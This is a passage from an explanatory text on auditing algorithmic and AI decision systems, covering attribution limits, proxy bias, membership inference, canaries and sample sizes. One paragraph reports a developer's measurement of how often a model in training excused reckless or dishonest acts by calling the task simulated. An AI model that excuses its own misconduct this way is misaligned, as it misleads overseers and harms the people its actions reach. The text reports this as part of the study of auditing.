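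Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the Shapley values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order of the factors is unclear. This suits a lender that wants to know which factors matter for its type of model. It is the wrong remedy for the refused applicant, because a single model scored her and the average doesn't describe any single model. For her complaint, an accurate explanation of that model's decision is better, even if retraining could change the explanation.

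### The impossibility theorems

Even an exact Shapley value may not show what would happen to an applicant's score if she earned more. For example, three models score people on income alone, in a population with equal numbers at each income level. An applicant earns €2,000.

| Monthly income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| €1,500 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| €2,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
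| €2,500 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| €3,000 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Credit to income at €2,000** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Completeness requires the credit to equal her score minus the average score, so the credit is zero in all three models. But an extra €500 would raise her score in model A, lower it in model B and not change it in model C.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this can happen for any credit and any pattern of behaviour near the applicant. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets credit for its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the applicant's. The theorem also assumes that the models are flexible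 enough to behave differently farther from the applicant, as ordinary neural networks are, and that some of the comparison data lie outside her immediate neighbourhood.

Suppose an auditor uses such a credit to decide whether the score responds to income. The theorem puts a limit on the auditor's guaranteed accuracy:

worst-case share of real effects found + worst-case share of non-effects recognised ≤ 1

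Someone who flips a coin and ignores the model also reaches 1, which is why such methods are said to be potentially no better than random guessing. That claim covers the worst case among all models the auditor cannot rule out. It doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong half the time on the lender's network, and SHAP works perfectly for a model that only adds up weighted inputs.

The experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in realistic models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the person's data, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular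 data, but not reliably. On images, every method was close to chance.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, add that an explanation becomes useful once the auditor knows the model is simple in some respect. SHAP values reveal something about how a decision tree treats other applicants only if the tree's depth is limited. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have passed with an income of €2,400. On its own, this tells the auditor only about the outcome at €2,400. If the vendor can show that the score never moves by more than one point per €100, the auditor also knows roughly what would happen at €2,350.

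An auditor can measure an input's effect more directly by querying the model. To find out how another €500 would change the score, the auditor can enter the new amount and read the result. Searching for any effect takes more work. For a model with a limit on how fast its output can change, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would test whether small changes to ten inputs affect the output, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of finding a real effect. A vendor's server could process that many in minutes, so an auditor with query access rarely needs to infer from a Shapley value what queries can show directly.

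### Removing documents from a language model's input

The lender's agent reads documents instead of six figures, but the auditor can apply the same idea by removing one document at a time and measuring how much the probability of the answer changes. This fails when two documents contain the same fact. If two payslips both show the applicant's salary, the agent can still report it after the auditor removes either one. Each payslip's measured effect is therefore zero, even though removing both would leave the agent with no salary to report. Shapley values give each payslip half the credit, because they average over every order in which the documents could be added, and only the first payslip added supplies the salary.

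Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents, such as company reports that repeat a chart's figures in the text. They took questions that four models had answered correctly from six pages and covered up the passage a benchmark listed as the source. Then they covered up every copy of the fact they had found.

| Model | Still correct with the listed passage hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
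|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct in the first test but not in the second. For those answers, an auditor who hid only one passage would have wrongly concluded that the model did not need the fact. When a fact appeared in only one place, hiding it left 11% to 33% of answers correct. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers made sure that each of the main inputs repeated the fact. But repetition is common in the kind of document a lender handles. In their sample, 54% of questions about financial reports had a copy of the fact elsewhere, compared with 4% for tutorial slides.

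Some answers survived even the second test because the figure was still visible in a chart or logo. An auditor therefore has to search for copies in other forms, such as a salary that appears as a bank deposit. Software can help, but the model Yuan and colleagues used to look for copies found only about half of the pages that contained them. Searching for the exact figure found more of them, but also picked up many unrelated passages with the same number.

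Yuan and colleagues also distinguish between depending on a fact and reading it in a particular place. If two payslips state the salary and the answer fails only when both are missing, the auditor knows that the agent needed the salary but not which payslip it used. Equal Shapley credits for the two payslips don't show that it used both.

The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of documents. The applicant's form, two payslips, three bank statements and credit file are seven documents, which give 128 combinations. Running each combination 200 times, to allow for chance, takes 25,600 runs. An auditor can avoid most of these runs by grouping the documents that contain the same fact and removing each group as a whole.

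### A blinded audit of 32 clinical models

A language model can also choose the queries. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this in November 2026 on models in which they had planted faults, so they knew the right answers.

The researchers used data on 19,435 stroke patients from a trial in the 1990s. Each model predicted either death within six months or a wider outcome, death or dependency on others, from 25 facts recorded when the patient entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, a neural network and an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate curves for each input and for some pairs of inputs. They trained the models on patients who had joined by March 1995 and kept the later ones for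 testing.

Besides the eight clean models, they made three flawed copies of each, giving 32 models with 24 planted flaws. The flaws changed the log-odds, a scale on which these models add up risks:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

- Eight copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with a certain loss of vision. The log-odds fell by 1, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
- Eight reversed a known risk factor, so that older patients, for example, appeared less likely to die.
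- Eight had a sudden jump or drop of 1 at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra. It could run calculations and get a model's prediction for any patient it made up, but could not see the weights or any patient data. It had to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The instructions didn't mention planted flaws but named the three kinds of problem to report. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times in separate sessions. A program judged the answers by rules the researchers had fixed before the first run.

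The surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate that the researchers fitted. They were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42, so few doctors could read one quickly. The fit was worst for neural networks, at 0.941. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean networks raised the fit only slightly, from 0.947 to 0.951.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. All three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first.

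#### The reports that failed the check

The runs reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them by querying the model. To pass, a reported jump or subgroup effect had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds on average, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to lower the risk on average. Of the checkable reports, 655 (60%) failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. They then looked at what the failed reports described.

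| Result of the later analysis | Reports | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the model, but below the 0.25 limit | 412 | 63% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 12% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 25% |

Most of the failures were therefore not inventions. Nearly all of the 412 were small steps in the two kinds of model built from steps. Their median size was 0.15, which would raise a risk of 50% to 54%. But Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, and the first has no minimum size, so even a trivial report could count as present. The 164 reports that the analysis did not find are 15% of all those checked. Some of them may be true only of an unusual patient that GPT-6 Astra had made up.

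False alarms on the clean models are a bigger concern for an auditor. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them, and more problems per run (17) than on the flawed models (10). The first problem it listed, which was reliable for flawed models, passed the check in only six of those 21 runs. A real auditor doesn't know which kind of model they have, so they would have to check every serious report with fresh queries.

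#### The purpose-written script

Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary program for comparison. It found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. The program searched for subgroups with unusual predictions, tested whether known risk factors affected predictions in the wrong direction, and looked for large jumps. The comparison favours the program because Liu and Yang knew which flaws to look for, gave it the list of risk factors and had it use the same measurements as the check. GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own search and supply the medical knowledge.

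Still, an auditor with a definite list of faults should write the script, which is cheaper and easier to verify. A language model might be more useful when nobody knows what kind of fault to expect, but the experiment did not test that. The planted flaws were also large and came from a single dataset.

### Why a faithful description is not knowledge about patients

A perfect surrogate for the model with the reversed age effect would show that older patients are less likely to die, which is how the model behaves but is false of real patients. Clean models contain similar but smaller errors, because training fits some of the chance patterns in a particular group of patients along with the patterns that will recur. The more faithfully a surrogate copies the model, the more of these chance patterns it copies too.

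Liu and Yang measured this with the patients who joined the trial later. GPT-6 Astra had listed 601 relationships in the clean models that went beyond established medical knowledge, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk by more than expected. The researchers tested whether each one appeared in the later patients, in the same direction and clearly enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. Only 68 (11%) did, compared with 6% of the pairs of inputs that the researchers had picked at random and all 17 established relationships.

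A conventional statistical search of the original patient data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held up. When the researchers first discarded every relationship that was not clear in the original data, the two methods performed about equally, at 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the search. Most of the distinct relationships that survived from GPT-6 Astra's list were also on the search's list, so extracting them from a model had added little to what the data could show directly.

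Even a relationship that holds in later patients may not be causal. A drug given mainly to the sickest patients can predict death without contributing to it. The same limits apply to the lender's network. By changing the job length and observing the score, an auditor can establish that having seven months in a job lowers an applicant's score by seven points, but the auditor needs repayment records to find out whether people with short employment default more often.

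## Testing a claim that data were left out

When a lender says it left ethnic origin out of its decisions, it could mean that no model received ethnic origin as an input, that the decisions do not vary with it, or that nobody trained a model on it. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

| The lender's claim | What would refute it | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
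| "Ethnic origin was not an input." | A field or document that brought it into the run | The trace of the run |
| "Our decisions carry no information about ethnic origin." | Approval rates or scores that differ between groups by more than chance would explain | Past decisions, and the ethnic origin of each applicant |
| "We did not train on these customers' files." | Training records that list the files, or a planted marker that the model recognises | The training records, or markers placed beforehand |

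A log that covers every route into the model can settle whether ethnic origin was an input. The other two claims need different tests, because one concerns patterns across many applicants and the other concerns events before the run.

### How a proxy carries a withheld attribute

Suppose a lender's applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and the lender never records which. Half the applicants live in the north, where 80% belong to group A, and half live in the south, where 20% do. The model approves 70% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones, whatever their group. The approval rates are then:

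group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

The gap of 18 percentage points is the product of two differences. The share of group A that lives in the north is 60 points higher than the share of group B, and the approval rate is 30 points higher in the north than in the south (0.6 × 30 = 18). Deleting group membership from the data changes neither difference.

An auditor cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it. If the model ignored region and used income, and 80% of high earners belonged to group A, the same arithmetic would give 64% and 46%. A loan officer who recognised each applicant's group and favoured A could also produce those rates. The lender would have to change the model if it used region, and retrain or replace the officer if the officer favoured A. If the model used income, the lender might be able to justify the gap, provided income predicts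 repayment.

### Predicting the withheld attribute

To test whether the remaining inputs could act as a proxy for the group, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the group from them and tests it on applicants not used in training. In the example, guessing A for everyone in the north and B for everyone in the south is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The classifier should receive all the inputs together, because inputs that are weak predictors individually can be a strong predictor in combination. The auditor can then shuffle the group labels and retrain the classifier to measure how accurate it is by chance alone.

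A successful prediction shows that the information is available to the model, but the model may not use it. The auditor can test the decisions with a second classifier that is given only the model's output. Guessing A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused is right for 64% of group A and 54% of group B, or 59% overall. The decisions therefore carry some information about the group, though much less than the region does. If the model gives a score, the auditor should use that, because two groups can have the same approval rate but different scores. A result no better than chance is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a better classifier might succeed.

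To learn which input produces the gap, the auditor changes one input at a time and re-runs the applications. If changing northern applicants' region to the south leaves every score unchanged, the model isn't using region, even if region predicts the group well. Shapley values are a poor substitute for this test because some versions assign importance to inputs that the model ignores but that are correlated with inputs it uses.

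### Comparing like with like

In the example, the gap between the two groups' approval rates disappears when the auditor compares applicants from the same region. This clears the lender only if region is an acceptable reason for refusing someone. If it isn't, holding region constant hides the problem. The auditor should therefore decide which differences could justify a refusal before looking at the results.

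When there are many such differences, few applicants match on all of them. The auditor can then use a regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic at once:

approval = a + b × group + c × income + d × debt + …

Here approval is 1 or 0, and b is the gap between the groups after the regression controls for the other variables in the formula.

The New York State Department of Financial Services used this method after a dispute about Apple's credit card. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages of records from Apple and from Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. It also interviewed people who had complained and ran a regression on nearly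 400,000 New York applications. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination.

The bank could also explain each complaint. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records because, for example, only one of them was named on the mortgage or had held several cards.

This is good evidence that the bank treated similar credit records alike, but not that women and men received similar credit overall. The regulator warned that income and credit history reflect past discrimination. The published report omits the approval rates for women and men, the characteristics in the regression and the size of any remaining gap, so an outsider can't check whether the regulator controlled for a characteristic it should have questioned.

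### Health cost as a stand-in for need

A model can also disadvantage a group because of what it learned to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The industry estimated that it applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The software received a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but did not receive patients' race. Patients who scored in the top 3% qualified automatically.

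The researchers obtained the software's inputs and scores, along with later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts can miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

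The software had learned to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for need. It looked fair by that measure, because among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As reasons, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to worse treatment by the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

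To test this explanation, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. This experiment is better evidence of the cause than the gap in illness, because several mechanisms could have produced that gap.

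Human review did little to correct the problem. Doctors saw the scores and helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%.

An auditor of the lender's scoring network should likewise ask what the vendor trained it to predict. If the vendor trained it to predict officers' past decisions instead of repayments, the network may have learned the officers' prejudices even if its six inputs look harmless.

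### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam trained a model called Smart Check on past human judgements to pick out welfare applications for investigation. None of its 15 inputs stated gender, nationality or ethnic background. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports on its failure, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how journalists tested it.

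The results for the original model depend on what one counts:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The percentages imply that city staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. When those shares differ, no realistic model can make all the measures equal for both groups. The shares may be unreliable, because the city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement.

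The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged, so that each group would face needless investigations at the same rate. It retrained the model, giving applications worth investigating more weight if they came from people with a Western nationality and less if they did not. Applications not worth investigating were weighted the opposite way. On applications from 2021 and 2022, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. In its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

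Then the city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It was also hardly better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating. The city announced in November that it would shelve the project.

Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. The pass mark was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the change in who was investigated. The pilot gives auditors a reason to repeat a fairness test on new applicants after launch, especially when the developer has adjusted the model until it passed the test on earlier applicants.

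### Obtaining the attribute the system may not use

All these comparisons require data on the attribute that the system was supposed to exclude. The hospital in Obermeyer's study had patients' self-reported race on file. Amsterdam held demographic data but could not lawfully give journalists individual records, so it ran their calculations and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the city could have returned false figures, but saw no sign that it had. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly.

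The private lender may never have recorded applicants' ethnic origin. EU law allows it to process such data to look for bias only in exceptional cases, and some applicants will decline to answer. An auditor might guess each person's group from a name or address, but errors in those guesses can make the gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is.

In the example with two regions, suppose the auditor guesses that everyone in the north belongs to group A. The guess is right 80% of the time, but the measured gap is 70 − 40 = 30 points, when the true gap is 18. The guess exaggerates the gap because region also determines approval. If the guesses were equally accurate but their errors had nothing to do with approval, the measured gap would be too small:

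(0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 46) − (0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 46) = 10.8 points

The auditor should therefore compare the guesses with self-reported answers from some applicants, and check whether the guesses are wrong more often for applicants the lender approved or for those it refused.

### Finding evidence that a filter wrongly removed

An applicant may also complain that the system left out something it should have considered. In the refused applicant's trace, rule 9 removed two credit entries because they were more than six years old. If those entries were for loans she had repaid on time, the rule removed evidence in her favour.

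The auditor can first use the filter log to list everything each rule removed from a sample of applications. Someone who does not know the outcomes then marks each item as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. A rule that mostly removes favourable items needs a justification. To see whether a removal mattered in a particular case, the auditor restores the item and re-runs the application.

A re-run can miss important evidence if the model has no input for it. None of the scoring network's six figures records old loans, so the score may stay at 55 however relevant those loans are. The auditor then has to compare past borrowers who had the same score. If 4% of those with an old repaid loan defaulted, and 9% of those without one, the lender is discarding useful information. This comparison covers only people who received loans, so the result may not hold for applicants the lender refused.

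Some evidence never reaches the lender. The New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders, which make small short-term loans, do not typically report repayments to credit bureaus, although unpaid payday loans often appear in credit files. The credit file of someone who always repaid therefore usually doesn't show it. The lender's filter log would show nothing wrong, but an auditor could find the missing repayments by comparing the applicant's bank statements with the credit file.

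Omitted data may also turn out to be useless. After launching the Apple Card, Goldman Sachs offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second assessment based on their past purchases from Apple. It ended the programme after concluding that the purchase data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Training records and membership inference

Suppose the supplier of the lender's language model promised not to train it on customers' letters. The trace of a decision does not show what data the model was trained on, so the most direct evidence is a record of the training data, ideally with hashes that the supplier gave to someone else before training began.

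An auditor with full records only has to search them for the text. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its OLMo 2 models. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used this data to check that documents for an experiment were new to the model. They searched 8.3 tebibytes for shared passages of at least 40 words and removed 156 documents. The search could have missed shorter or heavily reworded overlaps. With a closed supplier, the auditor also has to establish that the records are complete.

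Without records, the auditor can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular item was in its training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier to recognise how a model's predictions differ between items it was trained on and items it was not. They needed only black-box access, and their targets included models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon.

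For language models, the usual tests need grey-box access, because they start from the probability that the model gives to each word fragment of a document:

score = average of ln(probability of each fragment)

Training on a document tends to raise its score. But a standard refusal letter also scores highly, even if the model never saw it, because its wording is predictable. The auditor therefore needs a threshold with a known false-positive rate, the share of unseen documents that the test wrongly flags. Measuring that rate requires unseen documents of the same kind as the suspected ones.

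Many early evaluations of membership tests compared old articles, which a model had probably seen, with articles published after its training. A program can often separate these by their dates and topics without using the model. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by matching seen and unseen texts in nine domains on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier that used only the words then did no better than chance. Of the 18 membership tests they tried, the best had an average AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. When they deliberately mismatched the texts, the AUROC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42.

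### Why such tests rarely prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests will not solve this problem. To know a test's false-positive rate, an accuser would have to know how the same model would score the document if the developer had trained it without that document. Nobody outside the company can retrain a large commercial model to find out.

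They also reject the usual substitutes. Articles published after training differ from earlier ones. An accuser can reduce that difference by comparing articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, but the developer may have last collected articles from that source a year earlier, in which case neither set was in the training data.

Unpublished drafts seem a better comparison, but publishing a text leads other people to write about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews and fan pages about him. In a related experiment, Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often misidentified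 unseen items as training data when they closely resembled real training items. A company under investigation could use those errors to discredit the auditor.

### Planted markers

An owner who plans ahead can avoid the need to retrain the model. Before publishing a document, the owner picks one code at random from a large set and hides it in the page, as a marker known as a canary. Later, the auditor ranks all the codes by the probability the model gives them. If the model never saw the chosen code, that code is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so:

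false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Here N is the number of codes, and the auditor accuses the developer only if the chosen code is among the top k. With 1,000 codes and k = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues note that the code must be chosen at random and must be meaningless, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere.

They accept two other kinds of proof that a model was trained on a text. An owner can watermark the text by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words, which a model trained on it may favour too. Or an accuser can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Such a passage proves that the model learned the text, but the developer may have copied it from a website other than the owner's.

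*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) turns planted markers into a standard statistical test. The auditor compares the model's log-probabilities on the markers with those on matched control texts, and calculates p, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model never saw the markers. The score is then:

score = Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, and a threshold of 2.326 gives 1%. These rates hold only if the markers and controls would have scored alike without training, so the owner should choose at random which texts to plant and which to keep as controls.

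Owners can use markers only if they added them before publishing the data. A developer may also remove the markers along with other odd text, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the data.

### One document or a whole collection

Banaei and colleagues repeated a late stage of the official training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion word fragments in the original order, but inserted some documents of their own. They had matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and they inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They used the institute's published model, trained without the insertions, as the reference, which gave them a comparison that accusers normally lack.

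The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. The average log-probability per word fragment rose by 0.0221 more for the inserted document than for the other document in the pair, which makes each fragment about 2% more probable. In 85% of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its partner.

This effect was too small and too variable to identify most individual documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the planned test caught 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined version caught 8.8%. If only one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the planned test would be false positives. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were an exception. The planned test caught 52% of them when each type of document had its own threshold.

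The evidence adds up quickly across a collection. For an 80% chance of detecting training at a false-positive rate of 5%, the approximate number of pairs is:

pairs needed ≈ (2.49 / d)²

Here d is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, or 0.0221 / 0.0309 ≈ 0.71. The formula gives about 12.3, so 13 pairs are enough. The number rises only to 14 if the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, but to 87 if the reference is a published earlier version of the model.

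Those numbers depend on the matching. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers from arXiv, and training on it also made other arXiv papers more probable, by 0.042 per fragment. An inserted arXiv paper gained only 0.023 more than its partner. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never seen with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. Testing more papers would not correct this error.

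The experiment therefore qualifies Zhang and colleagues' argument without refuting it. It relied on a coin flip and a reference model, which an outsider usually lacks. An owner can reproduce the coin flip by writing pairs of similar documents, publishing one from each pair at random and keeping the other private, but a suitable reference model is harder to obtain.

Documents are easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. Among arXiv papers, the share detected at a false-positive rate of 1% rose from about 6% after one appearance to 79% after eight, although the groups with repeated papers had only about 100 pairs each. Further training to turn the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place. But a negative result for a single letter does not show that the supplier left it out, because the test misses most documents that a model has seen only once.

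Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether a system used a type of data rather than a particular document. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, compared a system's answers with those of similar systems whose data they knew. In one test, they fine-tuned 100 copies of a small language model, half of them on data that included questions about politics and government. In another, they set up 120 versions of a company assistant, some of which could search restricted finance or personnel files. A classifier trained on 80 of these assistants used about ten well-chosen questions to identify, almost without error, those that could search restricted files. The method works with black-box access, but the auditor must first build the labelled systems and make them similar enough to the supplier's system for the comparison to be valid.

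## Drawing a sample of decisions for review

Tracing and re-running a single application can take an auditor hours, and the lender decides 40,000 a year. Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the agent passes a wrong income to the scoring network, as it did with the warehouse worker. The auditor has time to check the figures against the documents in only some of the applications. What the result reveals about the rest depends on how the auditor chose them.

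### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so the share of mistakes in the sample estimates the share in the whole year. To get within e of a rate p, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about this many decisions:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Vets use the same formula to decide how many animals to test. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives the example of a cattle disease that probably affects 15% of animals. A vet has to test 545 animals to measure the rate to within three percentage points. Stevenson warns that a margin can be relative or absolute. If the true rate is 40%, "within 10%" could mean 36% to 44% or 30% to 50%, so an auditor should state the margin in percentage points.

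For a stratified sample, the auditor divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Suppose clerks correct 2,000 applications a year by hand. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of these, so the auditor draws 200 corrected and 200 uncorrected applications instead.

| Stratum | Decisions a year | Reviewed | Wrong incomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
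| Corrected by a clerk | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Not corrected | 38,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |

The overall rate weights each stratum by its share of all decisions:

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 1%

Dividing all 21 mistakes by 400 would overstate the error rate, at more than 5%, because half the sample comes from a group that makes up only a twentieth of the decisions. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 400 purely random decisions, but the auditor also learns that mistakes are far more common in hand-corrected applications.

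Anthropic used this kind of weighting to estimate how often Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts during training by writing that the website or application was simulated. It graded samples from families of tasks and weighted the results by family size. In certain computer and website tasks, the rate was 0.65% early in training and 0.14% late. Across all training episodes it was about 0.025%, so a simple random sample of 300 episodes would have contained no examples about 93% of the time.

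In a risk-based sample, the auditor picks the decisions most likely to contain a failure. Suppose 1% of all applications have a wrong income, and hand-corrected applications are ten times as likely as others to have one. About 6.9% of the hand-corrected applications would then have a wrong income, and the auditor would need to review 42 of them for a 95% chance of finding a mistake, compared with about 300 applications in a random sample. But if hand-corrected applications are in fact no riskier than the rest, reviewing 42 would give only a 34% chance. A risk-based sample can therefore let the auditor find failures with fewer reviews, but the auditor can estimate an overall rate from it only by knowing how much riskier the chosen cases are.

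### When a sample contains no failures

Suppose the auditor checks 300 random applications and every income is right. If a share p of all incomes were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At the usual 5% level of risk, the auditor can rule out any p that makes the result less likely than 5%. For n cases, the limit is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have performed an operation on more than 30 patients without complications. If the lender's sample of 300 applications contains no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, which would still be 400 applicants a year.

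The same sample says very little about rarer failures.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 cases include a failure | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

Failure rates like those in the bottom row do occur. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs of a fine-tuned language model. An auditor who had tested that model 300 times would probably have seen no failures.

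Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, meaning a test that finds no harmful answers, should change an auditor's mind. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half of it, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger tests of this type and look for other evidence.

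The figure of 30,000 applies to new decisions by a system that fails once in 10,000 on average. An auditor may instead want to know about the 40,000 decisions the lender has already made. Suppose exactly four of them have a wrong income. Because the auditor never draws the same decision twice, the chance of missing all four falls faster as the sample grows:

chance of missing all four ≈ (1 − n / 40,000)⁴

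Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 21,100, or just over half the year's decisions. To be certain that none was wrong, the auditor would have to check all 40,000 without making a mistake. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* likewise notes that a sample always leaves some uncertainty about whether disease is absent.

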